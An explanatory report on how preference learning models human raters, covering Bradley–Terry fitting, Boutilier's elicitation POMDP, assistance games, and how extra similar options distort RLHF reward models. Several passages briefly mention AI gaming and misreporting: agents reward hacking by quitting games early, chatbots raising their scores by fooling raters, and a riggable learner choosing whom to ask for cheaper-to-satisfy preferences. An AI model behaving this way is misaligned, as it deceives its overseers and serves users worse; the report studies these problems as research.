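# How preference learning models human raters whose answers depend on the queries they are given

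## How preferences are learned from queries and answers

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system estimates what people want from their judgements. A program shows a person two things, such as two clips of a robot moving or two replies to the same question, and the person picks one. What the program shows is called a query, and the person who answers is the rater (also called the user, annotator or trainer). From hundreds or thousands of answers, the program estimates the rater's reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or behaviour a number, with higher numbers for those the rater wants more. Further training then looks for behaviour that scores well under this estimate.

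A designer cannot infer a reward function from an answer alone. The designer also needs a response model, which is an assumption about how likely a rater is to give each answer, given the query and the rater's reward function. This assumption matters a lot because people react to what a system offers them, as other parts of its environment do.

### Why designers learn a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. Training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that it collects as much reward as possible. Somebody has to supply the reward. This is easy in a board game, where a win can count as one and a loss as zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its designer would have to express a well-scrambled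 egg as a formula over the robot's sensor readings.

Rough substitutes for the intended objective tend to go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards, and others that pursued intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal. Researchers call this reward hacking.

People can instead show the machine what to do, but only if they can do the task themselves, and nobody can demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and a non-human shape. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people also often demonstrate something other than what they want the machine to do. Judging is easier than demonstrating. In his textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert writes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Comparing also seems easier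 than scoring, since Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more readily than consistent scores.

The remaining problem is that an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, more than any rater can watch. So the designer collects a small number of answers, fits a reward function to them, and uses that function in place of the rater for the rest of training.

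### One comparison, followed through

Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed. Their program cut the robot's attempts into clips of one to two seconds and showed them to a rater in pairs. The rater could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. If the rater preferred a clip in which the robot tipped backwards to one in which it fell on its front, the program stored the pair with that answer. It stored a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded any pair the rater declined to compare.

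The reward function is a neural network. It takes one moment of behaviour, meaning what the robot senses and what it does, and returns a number. The reward of a whole clip, R, is the sum over its moments. To connect these sums with the rater's pick, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

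In *Lecture 2* of his course on training language models, Lambert derives the formula above from a simpler idea. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of both items' strengths. Writing each strength as exp(R) gives the formula and lets the score R take any value, positive or negative. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who wins.

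If R(A) = 3 and R(B) = 2, the difference is 1, and the rater is expected to choose clip A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73, or about 73% of the time. Rewards of 103 and 102 give the same probability, so the system can learn the differences between rewards from comparisons, but not their absolute level.

| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better option | The same, if 10% of answers are random |
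|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 95% |

The last column uses Christiano and colleagues' modified response model, which assumes that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes slip even when the choice is obvious. The change matters most at the bottom of the table. Under the plain formula, a wrong answer at a difference of 8 should occur about once in 3,000 comparisons, so a single careless click would count as strong evidence that the estimated rewards are wrong. Under the modified model, such an answer should occur about once in 20 comparisons.

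Fitting adjusts the network to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Leaving the random answers aside, if the network scores A 1 point higher than B and the rater picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and the correction to the estimated difference is nearly three times as large. Because the network scores moments and not whole clips, each correction also shifts its scores for similar moments in clips that no rater saw, which is how a few answers can be enough to teach a behavior. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 queries, which took less than an hour of human time.

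This method keeps one best estimate (in practice, an average over several networks). A Bayesian system instead starts with a probability for every candidate reward function. After each answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance of that answer under that candidate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For example, two candidates might start at 50% each, with one scoring A 1 point higher than B and the other scoring B 1 point higher than A. If the rater picks A once, the first candidate's probability rises to 73%.

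The response model makes more assumptions than are obvious from its formula. Kaufmann and colleagues write the likelihood of a set of answers as a product of Bradley–Terry factors, one for each answer, all with the same reward function. The order of the answers therefore doesn't affect the result. The thousandth answer counts the same as the first, and the formula has no term for what the rater saw in between.

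The model allows for inconsistent answers. If a rater picks A over B in 73 trials out of 100, the fitted reward difference is about 1. But if a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, once each, the best fit gives all three the same reward and assigns each answer a probability of one half. The rater may have had a clear reason for each choice, but the fitted reward function would not reflect it.

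Christiano and colleagues compared human raters on the same tasks with a synthetic rater, a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On most of seven Atari games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. They suggest that human error, disagreement between contractors, and the uneven pace at which contractors worked may explain the gap. On one simulated robot, though, human answers did clearly better than synthetic ones. The instructions had asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. The raters' answers therefore depended on the wording of the task as well as on the clips.

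### Human feedback in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward function fitted to human judgements. Its best-known use is in chatbots. Developers start with a language model already trained to follow instructions. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One reply explains how air scatters the shorter wavelengths of sunlight, and the other calls it "basically just physics". The developers use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model to many such picks. The reward model is usually a language model with an added output that gives a single score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot, now called the policy, towards replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

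Some AI companies still used human comparisons to train their models in 2026, though it is hard to establish how much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that paid crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the material used in the later stages of training its Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists human-generated text, users' interactions with its products, synthetic data and work by experienced professionals, but doesn't mention comparisons. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training.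 Models can also make the comparisons, and Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest systems.

### Fixed answers and learning while acting

A system can learn preferences from answers collected beforehand. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a commercial service that works this way. The customer supplies prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred reply, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more probable. If the wording or order of the queries swayed the raters, the data already contain that bias, but the learner cannot add to it because it does not choose the queries.

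The other possibility is to learn while acting, as with the backflipping robot. The robot practised using the current reward estimate while the program picked new pairs of clips from that practice for the rater and updated the estimate as answers came in. To choose the pairs, the program kept three reward networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and sent the rater those on which the networks' predictions differed most. This rule was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

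Asking queries throughout training mattered more. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the queries at the start, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played endless, repetitive volleys. The agent was still a beginner when the early clips were recorded, and a reward function fitted to them captured only part of what the game rewards. The synthetic rater answered the queries in this test, and it makes no mistakes and never changes, so the case for asking during training does not depend on any human weakness.

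Companies that buy human comparisons for chatbots often fall between the two settings. According to Lambert, the data in a typical contract arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the replies that raters compare should come from the current family of models, because models differ in how they write. The answers within a batch are fixed, but each new batch depends on what the model learned from the previous one.

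When a system learns while acting, its queries are among its actions, and the rater's answers are among the results. What the rater sees depends on the policy's earlier behavior, which in turn depends on the rater's earlier answers. This is harmless as long as queries only reveal preferences the rater already has. One standard model of the process, the partially observable Markov decision process, typically builds in this assumption by treating the rater's reward function as a hidden state that queries reveal but do not change. If a query can also change the rater, or how the rater answers, then the system partly produces the evidence it learns from.

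### Answers that do not fit together

Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s justifies putting a person's preferences on a single scale if they meet a few conditions, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold for raters: their preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular on complex matters. He takes these points from psychology and economics and does not measure how often they arise among raters, so they are reasons for doubt more than estimates of error. In *The Nature of Preferences*, he reports that some behavioural economists have gone further and argued that preferences do not exist, and that the word is a convenient label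 for habits, norms and duties that show up in what people choose.

Suppose a rater picks reply A over reply B in the morning and B over A in the afternoon. Perhaps the replies appeared in the opposite order the second time, and the rater leans towards whichever comes first. A response model that accounted for this bias would reconcile both answers with one reward function. Perhaps instead a day of reading chatbot prose has taught the rater to dislike padding. Both answers were then right when the rater gave them, and somebody has to decide which one the system should follow. Or the rater may have had no prior view about such replies and formed one each time from whatever the question brought to mind. More queries would then not help much, because the rater had no settled preference to learn.

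When a rater gives conflicting answers to two queries, the model of the rater may be wrong, the rater may have changed, or the rater may have had no settled preference to begin with. The database contains the same two entries in each case, so we can't tell from them alone which explanation is right.

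## The rater as a hidden state that queries do not change

The simplest way to deal with contradictory answers is to rule out two of those explanations by assuming that the rater has a settled reward function and that nothing during the questioning changes it. Every contradiction then comes from a mistake in answering, and a system can deal with such mistakes by collecting more answers and weighing them together. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, turned this idea into a mathematical model.

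### Boutilier's model

A system has to make one decision on a user's behalf. In one of Boutilier's examples, it bids for four goods in four separate auctions. The system has the probability of each outcome under each decision, but not how much the user wants each outcome. The user's utility function u measures this, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and serves as the reward function. A decision is worth the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The system can ask the user questions before it decides, but each question carries a penalty for the user's mental effort, the time and the computing.

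Boutilier's version of the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent gets only noisy signs of the true state, has these parts:

- The hidden state is the user's utility function.
- The actions are queries and final decisions. A final decision ends the session.
- The observations are the user's answers.
- The response model is Pr(r | q, u), where r is the answer and q the query.
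- The payoff is the utility of the final decision, less the cost of the queries.

A POMDP also needs a rule for how the hidden state changes from one step to the next. In robot navigation, for instance, the hidden state is the robot's position, which changes as it drives. Boutilier's rule is that "the underlying utility function u never changes", which is the static-preference assumption.

His main type of query is the standard gamble. The system asks whether the user would rather have outcome i for certain, or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst with probability 1 − l. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, so the gamble's expected utility is l, and a user who prefers the certain outcome values it at l or more. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a medical version. A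 patient imagines having a condition that limits everyday activities, then says whether they would take a pill that cures it p percent of the time and otherwise causes a painless death.

Boutilier allows for mistakes with a fixed error rate for each type of question, 3% in his experiments. A fixed rate is a simplification. Chajewska and colleagues note that people make more mistakes the closer the two options are in value, a pattern that the Bradley–Terry model reproduces.

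After each answer, the system uses Bayes' rule to update P, its probabilities for u. The value of having probabilities P, written V(P), is the larger of the value of the best immediate decision and the value of asking the best query.

V(P) = max{ max_d EU(d, P), max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) V(P_r) ] }

EU(d, P) is the expected utility of decision d, c(q) is the cost of the query, and P_r stands for the probabilities revised after answer r. The factor γ, just below 1, makes later payoffs count slightly less. V appears on both sides because an answer may lead to another query.

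### Why looking one question ahead can fail

Chajewska and colleagues had used a simpler rule. For each question, their program calculated how much better the decision would be, on average, if it asked that question and then decided at once. It asked the question with the largest expected improvement, then repeated the process until the expected loss from stopping fell below a threshold. They tried the method on decisions about prenatal testing, with 108 possible outcomes and utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women. Under the looser of two thresholds, the program needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss of utility was between 0.01 and 0.04. The answers came from the stored utility functions, so the test shows how few questions are enough if people answer consistently, but not whether people do answer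 consistently.

Boutilier built an example in which a system following the simpler rule asks no questions. There are seven outcomes. Outcome 7 is a safe choice with a utility of about 0.75, and the other six form a circle. Two neighbouring outcomes in the circle have a utility of about 0.95 each for the user, and the other four about 0.05 each, but the system does not know which pair the user prefers. One decision delivers outcome 7 for certain. Each of the other six decisions gives an even chance of two neighbouring outcomes in the circle.

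Before any questions, each of these six bets has an expected utility of 0.35, so the safe choice is best. Suppose the system asks about outcome 2 and learns, without error, that the user loves it. Its partner is either outcome 1 or outcome 3. A bet on outcomes 1 and 2 has a utility of 0.95 if the partner is outcome 1 and 0.50 if it is outcome 3, which averages 0.725. That is less than the safe choice's 0.75. No single answer can change the decision, so a program that looks one question ahead assigns no value to any question and takes the safe choice. But a second question, about outcome 1, would identify the pair and raise the utility to 0.95. Three well-chosen questions are always enough. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 for each question, so they reduce utility by at most 0.06, while the better decision raises it by 0.20.

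His own program could only approximate V, and it sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Planning several questions ahead also depends more on the assumption that preferences are static than choosing a single question does. Learning that the user loves outcome 2 is useful only if the user still loves it after the question about outcome 1.

### Fixed preferences and independent answers

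Boutilier's model contains another assumption, which is easy to mistake for the first. Suppose a rater's utility for some outcome is equally likely to lie above or below 0.5. The system asks which it is, and the rater gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the rater answers "yes, above", the probability of "above" is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

The system asks the same question again, and the rater says yes again. Treating this as a fresh reading gives

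(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.988.

But perhaps the rater remembered the first answer and repeated it. The second "yes" was then certain whether the utility was above or below 0.5, so it carries no information and the correct figure is still 0.90. The static-preference assumption holds because the rater's utility did not change. The calculation was wrong because it treated the two answers as independent.

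This second assumption is called conditional independence of answers. It means that, given the reward function, one answer provides no further information about another. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) state it explicitly in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, for a recommender system that shows users a few items and asks which they like best. It is implicit in Boutilier's model, because Pr(r | q, u) is not conditioned on earlier answers. The usual product of Bradley–Terry factors also relies on it.

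The error grows with each repeated answer. Each independent "yes" multiplies the odds of "above" by nine, so ten of them would put those odds at about 3.5 billion to one. If the last nine only repeat the first, the correct odds are still nine to one.

Conversely, answers can be independent while the preference changes. Suppose the rater's utility has a 20% chance of crossing 0.5, in either direction, between the two questions, and each answer reports the utility at that moment with an independent 10% chance of error. After the first "yes" and the possible change, the probability that the utility is above 0.5 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The second "yes" raises it to 0.962.

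| What happened between the two "yes" answers | Probability that the utility is now above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Utility fixed, second answer fresh | 0.988 |
| Utility fixed, even chance that the rater repeated the first answer from memory | 0.940 |
| Utility fixed, rater certainly repeated the first answer | 0.900 |
| 20% chance that the utility crossed 0.5, second answer fresh | 0.962 |

A designer can keep the POMDP and drop the independence assumption by adding the rater's memory to the hidden state. Queries then change the hidden state by adding memories, although the utility function in it remains fixed. Whether queries change the state therefore depends on how the state is defined. *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023) defines it as the learner's dataset and reward estimate, so a query changes the state by design, but the change is entirely in the learner.

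A person with fixed preferences may also still be learning what they are. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models a person choosing among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The person sees the payoffs, but a robot meant to help sees only the person's choices. Early choices are partly exploration, so they are weaker evidence of what the person wants than later ones. In simulations, a robot with the right model of how the person learns reduced the losses of most kinds of learner. A robot that assumed the person already knew the best option and erred only at random could do more harm than no robot at all. Checking only whether preferences were static would have missed this problem, because the payoffs never changed.

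### Assistance games

In Boutilier's model the user only answers questions. People who work with a machine also show it how to do tasks, correct it and do part of the job themselves. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game with two players, a human and a robot. Researchers now call such games assistance games.

The game starts with a random draw of the state of the world and of θ, a set of reward parameters that describe what the human wants. Only the human sees θ. At each step both players act, the world changes, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and θ. The robot knows the form of this function but not θ, so it must infer θ from what the human does. Because the reward is shared, if the human wants coffee, the robot should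 learn to fetch it for the human without wanting any itself. The reward parameters are defined as "static", so the game keeps the assumption that Boutilier made about utility functions.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, see an advantage in assistance games over RLHF, in which a chatbot can raise its score by fooling the people who judge it. In an assistance game the reward depends on what the human really wants, so deceiving the human gains nothing. This is true of the game as defined, but a robot that plays it still has to infer θ from human behavior. If its model of that behavior is wrong, it can pursue the wrong goal without deceiving anyone.

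### Folding the human into the environment

A game with two players is much harder to solve than a problem with one. But suppose the human follows a fixed rule, π_H(a_H | s, θ), which gives the probability of each human action in each situation. The robot then doesn't need to treat the human as a player. For every robot action, it can average over what the human might do:

Pr(s′ | s, θ, a_R) = Σ over a_H of π_H(a_H | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)

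T is the physical rule for how the world responds to both actions, and s′ is the next state. The human's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. The human is now part of how the world responds to the robot, like friction or the weather, except that the human's behavior depends on the hidden θ and so gives evidence about it. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the general result to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues, which showed that finding the robot's best reply to a fixed human policy is the same as solving a single-agent POMDP.

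In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) built an assistant on this principle to help people find folders on a computer. The hidden state is the folder the user is looking for, and the assistant offers shortcuts. Suppose users click on a shortcut 95% of the time if it leads to their folder and 5% of the time if it does not. To the assistant, offering the shortcut is an action that opens the shortcut's folder with probability 0.95 or 0.05, depending on whether the user is looking for that folder, which the assistant can't see. A click multiplies the odds that the shortcut leads to the user's folder by 19. Fern and colleagues assume that the goal stays constant until the user reaches it and that the user has no memory, so the user's next action depends only on the goal and the current folder. They add that a more complex model of the user could replace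 the second assumption.

Boutilier's model is a special case of this construction in which the human's only actions are answers, and the response model is the fixed rule for giving them.

The approach can work with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible structures was the goal. They fitted a model of human players by imitation, held it fixed and trained the assistant with it. The simulated player took 200 building actions and completed 71% of the house when it worked alone, compared with 158 actions and 80% with the assistant. The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions that human participants needed. However, each game assigns the human a particular house to build, so it can test whether an assistant infers a goal, but not whether the goal would have stayed the same if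 the human had been free to choose it.

### What is lost when the human adapts

A person who knows that a robot is watching has a reason to behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example about office supplies. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

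Let θ be 0.49, a slight preference for staples. A human who thinks only about the current turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behavior concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. But if the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 on the first turn, the human gains 4.1 on the second.

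So the human does better to make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A human who ignored the robot would do so only when θ was exactly 0.5. The rule the robot assumed the human followed was correct as long as the human ignored the robot, but the way the robot learned gave the human a reason to break it. The robot still makes the right products in this case, but its estimate of θ would be wrong and it would have no way to detect the error. A rater of chatbot replies might do something similar, rejecting the slightly better of two replies because it contains a habit the rater wants the model to lose.

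Fern and colleagues treat the human as part of the environment, acting by a fixed rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that this leaves out the human's incentive to teach the robot. If the human's behavior depends on what the robot will conclude from it, then what the robot should conclude depends on the human's whole strategy, including what the human would have done with other preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

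Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a second way of turning the game into a POMDP, which keeps the teaching. They imagine a coordinator who writes a plan for both players before the human learns θ. The plan must specify a human action for every value θ might take, so with 3 actions and 10 possible values there are 3^10, or 59,049, human plans to consider at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their solutions, the human teaches and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching. Their method also allows for humans who are not fully rational. But the coordinator is still imaginary, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed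 plan.

A designer therefore has to guess whether people will teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which wrong guess is worse. A literal human simply pursues the goal, while a teaching human chooses actions that will inform a robot. A literal robot expects a literal human, and a teaching-aware robot expects a teacher. Writing U for the payoff the two share, they proved that

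U(teaching human, teaching-aware robot) ≥ U(teaching human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, literal robot) ≥ U(literal human, teaching-aware robot).

By definition, the teaching-aware robot is the best reply to a teaching human, a teaching human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, and the literal robot is the best reply to a literal human. So mistaking a literal human for a teacher is never better than mistaking a teacher for a literal human.

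Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 online participants who had moved through a grid with colored tiles, some of which lost them points. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would see their route, and they earned the learner's points as well. The teaching-aware robot did significantly worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second, as the theorem predicts. The literal robot also did slightly better than the teaching-aware robot with the second group, but that difference was not significant. This was partly because only 70% of the second group behaved more like the model of a teacher than like the model of a literal human. In simulations, that mixture reduced the teaching-aware robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot, which did not account for the whole gap.

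Milli and Dragan prove, with an artificial example, that a model that predicts people better can make a robot worse at inferring what they want. The robot starts by assuming that two reward functions are equally likely, although one is twice as common in the data, and the less accurate model of behavior happens to cancel that error. A designer therefore can't judge a response model only by how well it predicts answers.

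All these models keep θ fixed while the human's behavior adapts. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows the human's preferences to differ from one round of a repeated game to the next, as long as the whole sequence is settled before the game begins. The paper gives efficient learning algorithms for this case and proves fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance when the preferences can adapt during play to what the assistant does.

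### Four ways an answer can depend on a query

In all of these models, the answer depends on the query, since otherwise there would be no point in asking. This dependence can take at least four forms, though the division is this report's own and not one the papers above make. A music service, for example, might want to know how much jazz to play.

The answer may inform the service about a fixed preference. For example, a listener picks jazz over folk, and later picks blues over jazz. The answers differ because the questions differ, and together they reveal a ranking the listener already had. This is the only way answers depend on queries in Boutilier's model, Pr(r | q, u), where the query q varies and u stays fixed.

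The listener may also express the same preference differently in different contexts. When asked again about jazz and folk, the listener might choose folk because the list now includes a third style, because the question mentions a party, or because repeating an earlier answer is easier than thinking. The listener's tastes have not changed, but the service needs a response model that includes context, Pr(r | q, c, u), where c is the context, including the listener's memory of earlier questions. If the model leaves out c, the service will attribute the effects of context to taste, and may count a repeated answer as new evidence.

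In a third case, the query changes the preference itself. The service asks about jazz by playing ten jazz tracks, and by the tenth the listener has come to like jazz. Every answer was accurate when the listener gave it. The service needs a rule for how tastes change, Pr(u′ | u, q), in place of Boutilier's rule that they never do. Such models exist, but someone still has to choose between the old taste and the new one. The same ten tracks may well have also informed the service about the listener's original taste, so one query can have more than one of these effects.

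Finally, the agent may pick whose answer counts. Suppose a father who likes jazz and a daughter who likes metal share the account, and the service can ask either of them. Even if neither changes their mind, both answer honestly, and the response model for each is perfectly accurate, the service learns a different reward function depending on whom it asks. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* defines reward learning as any rule that turns a history of actions and observations into probabilities for the candidate reward functions, which includes this case. The agent's own actions are part of that history, which can make the learning process riggable, meaning that the agent can shift the expected result. If jazz is cheaper to supply and the service scores itself by the preferences it has recorded, it does better by asking the father.

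## Answers that depend on the options shown

A rater who picks the best of four replies may weigh two of them differently from a rater who sees only those two. The Bradley–Terry model covers pairs. For longer lists, designers usually extend it to the multinomial logit model, which gives the probability that a rater chooses option x from a set S:

P(x | S) = exp(R(x)) / Σ over y in S of exp(R(y))

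Dividing this by the probability of another option z in the same set cancels the sum:

P(x | S) / P(z | S) = exp(R(x) − R(z))

The right-hand side does not contain S, so the odds between x and z are the same whatever other options S includes. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, show why independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails for language. In their example, a chatbot has to guess a stranger's favorite pet, and half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. People offered "dog" and "cat" split evenly, so the two words get equal rewards. If "feline" is added, the logit model gives each word a third of the choices, so adding a synonym for "cat" lowers the predicted share for "dog" from 1/2 to 1/3. In reality, dog lovers would still pick "dog" and cat lovers would split between the other two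 words, giving 1/2 for "dog" and 1/4 each for "cat" and "feline". The odds of "dog" against "cat" would then rise from 1 to 2, which IIA rules out. Most replies that a chatbot can write have similar near-equivalents.

### How three similar replies lose to one

Suppose each query holds three detailed replies and one brief reply. 60% of raters prefer detail and don't care which detailed reply they get, so each of those replies gets 20% of the choices and the brief one gets 40%. Fitting the logit model to these shares gives

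exp(R(brief) − R(detailed)) = 0.40 / 0.20 = 2,

so the brief reply's reward is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. For a query with one reply of each style, the fitted model predicts that 67% of raters will prefer the brief one, when only 40% do. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards the style that most raters like less.

If a share p of raters prefer detail, each of the three detailed replies gets p/3 of the choices and the brief one gets 1 − p. The brief reply gets the highest reward whenever 1 − p > p/3, which means p < 3/4, so it can win even when most raters prefer detail.

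| Raters who prefer detail | Choices for each detailed reply | Choices for the brief reply | Fitted prediction: raters who prefer detail in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| 70% | 23% | 30% | 44% |
| 75% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 27% | 20% | 57% |

In general, the fitted model favors a style only if the style's share of the choices exceeds its share of the options. In a pair with one reply of each style, each makes up half the options, so the model favors the style chosen more often.

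Training on raters' choices can steer a model away from the responses most raters prefer, even if it already produces them often. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, 60% of raters preferred one category of message, and the language model that wrote the options produced that category 80% of the time. With two options per query and enough data, the trained model consistently produced the popular category. With larger sets, it consistently produced the unpopular one, because raters who preferred the popular category usually split their choices among several messages.

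A further experiment used real language models, with GPT-4 in place of human raters. The prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. There were two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query in the first set offered one reply from each model, while each query in the second offered one GPT-3.5 reply and three GPT-4 replies. As the rater, GPT-4 was instructed to choose the best informative answer 70% of the time and the best concise answer 30% of the time. It picked a GPT-4 reply in about 70% of the queries in both sets.

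The reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the choices in 1,000 test pairs, roughly the highest accuracy possible when 30% of raters want the opposite. It almost always gave the GPT-4 reply the higher score. The one trained on four replies was right less than half the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 reply higher. This reversal is expected because a 70% majority is just under the 75% threshold. By the same arithmetic, an 80% majority would have prevented it. These results come from a single prompt, although the paper reports similar results with others.

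The paper's explanation contains an error. It describes a rater who picks a concise reply over an informative one with probability 2/5, and says that under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), adding two more informative replies would raise this probability to 2/3. The formula lowers it to 2/11. The fitted model gives the concise reply more reward because raters still choose it more often than IIA predicts.

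Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a long list into several pairs, but warn that this may have its own flaws. Simply recording the chosen reply as beating each of the others doesn't help. Suppose 100 raters each choose from three detailed replies and one brief one. The 60 who like detail produce 60 wins for a detailed reply over the brief one, and the 40 who like brevity produce 120 wins for the brief reply, which still leads by two to one. Full rankings do better because every rater then supplies three comparisons between the styles, giving 180 wins for detail and 120 for brevity. Tang and Feng (2025) note in *Beyond Pairwise* that the developers of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, collected rankings and turned them into all possible pairs.

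Some training methods go wrong even when raters compare only pairs of replies. Inclusive learning, for example, uses the chatbot's probability of writing a reply as that reply's reward. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an idea with 10 equivalent wordings and 40% prefer an idea with 100. The method makes each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other. But the other idea has ten times as many wordings, so the chatbot expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time (15/115). Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favor long messages, which have more equivalent wordings than short ones.

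### Every kind of feedback as a choice

People also teach machines by demonstrating, correcting and switching them off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed reading all of these as choices from a set of options:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ over c′ in C of exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is what the person did and C is the set of things the person could have done. The grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behavior, which the reward function r can score. β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. This is the logit formula again, so it also implies IIA.

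| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviors shown | That behavior |
| Demonstration | Every behavior the person could have shown | That behavior |
| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | The robot stays where it is, or carries on as planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person could have given | Any behavior that complies with it |
| State of a room | Every state it could be in | Any past human behavior that leads to that state |

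The options a person passed over are part of the evidence about what they want. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. If a carpet beside a paved path has no footprints, people have probably been avoiding it. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also evidence. Someone who uses the off switch when they could have made a small correction probably thinks the robot is about to do something serious.

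When a rater compares options, the program has a record of them because it displayed them. For most other feedback, it has to assume what the options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the inferred reward worse.

### When the system is wrong about the options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The purchase isn't evidence for any of these preferences, because the shopper considered only one pack.

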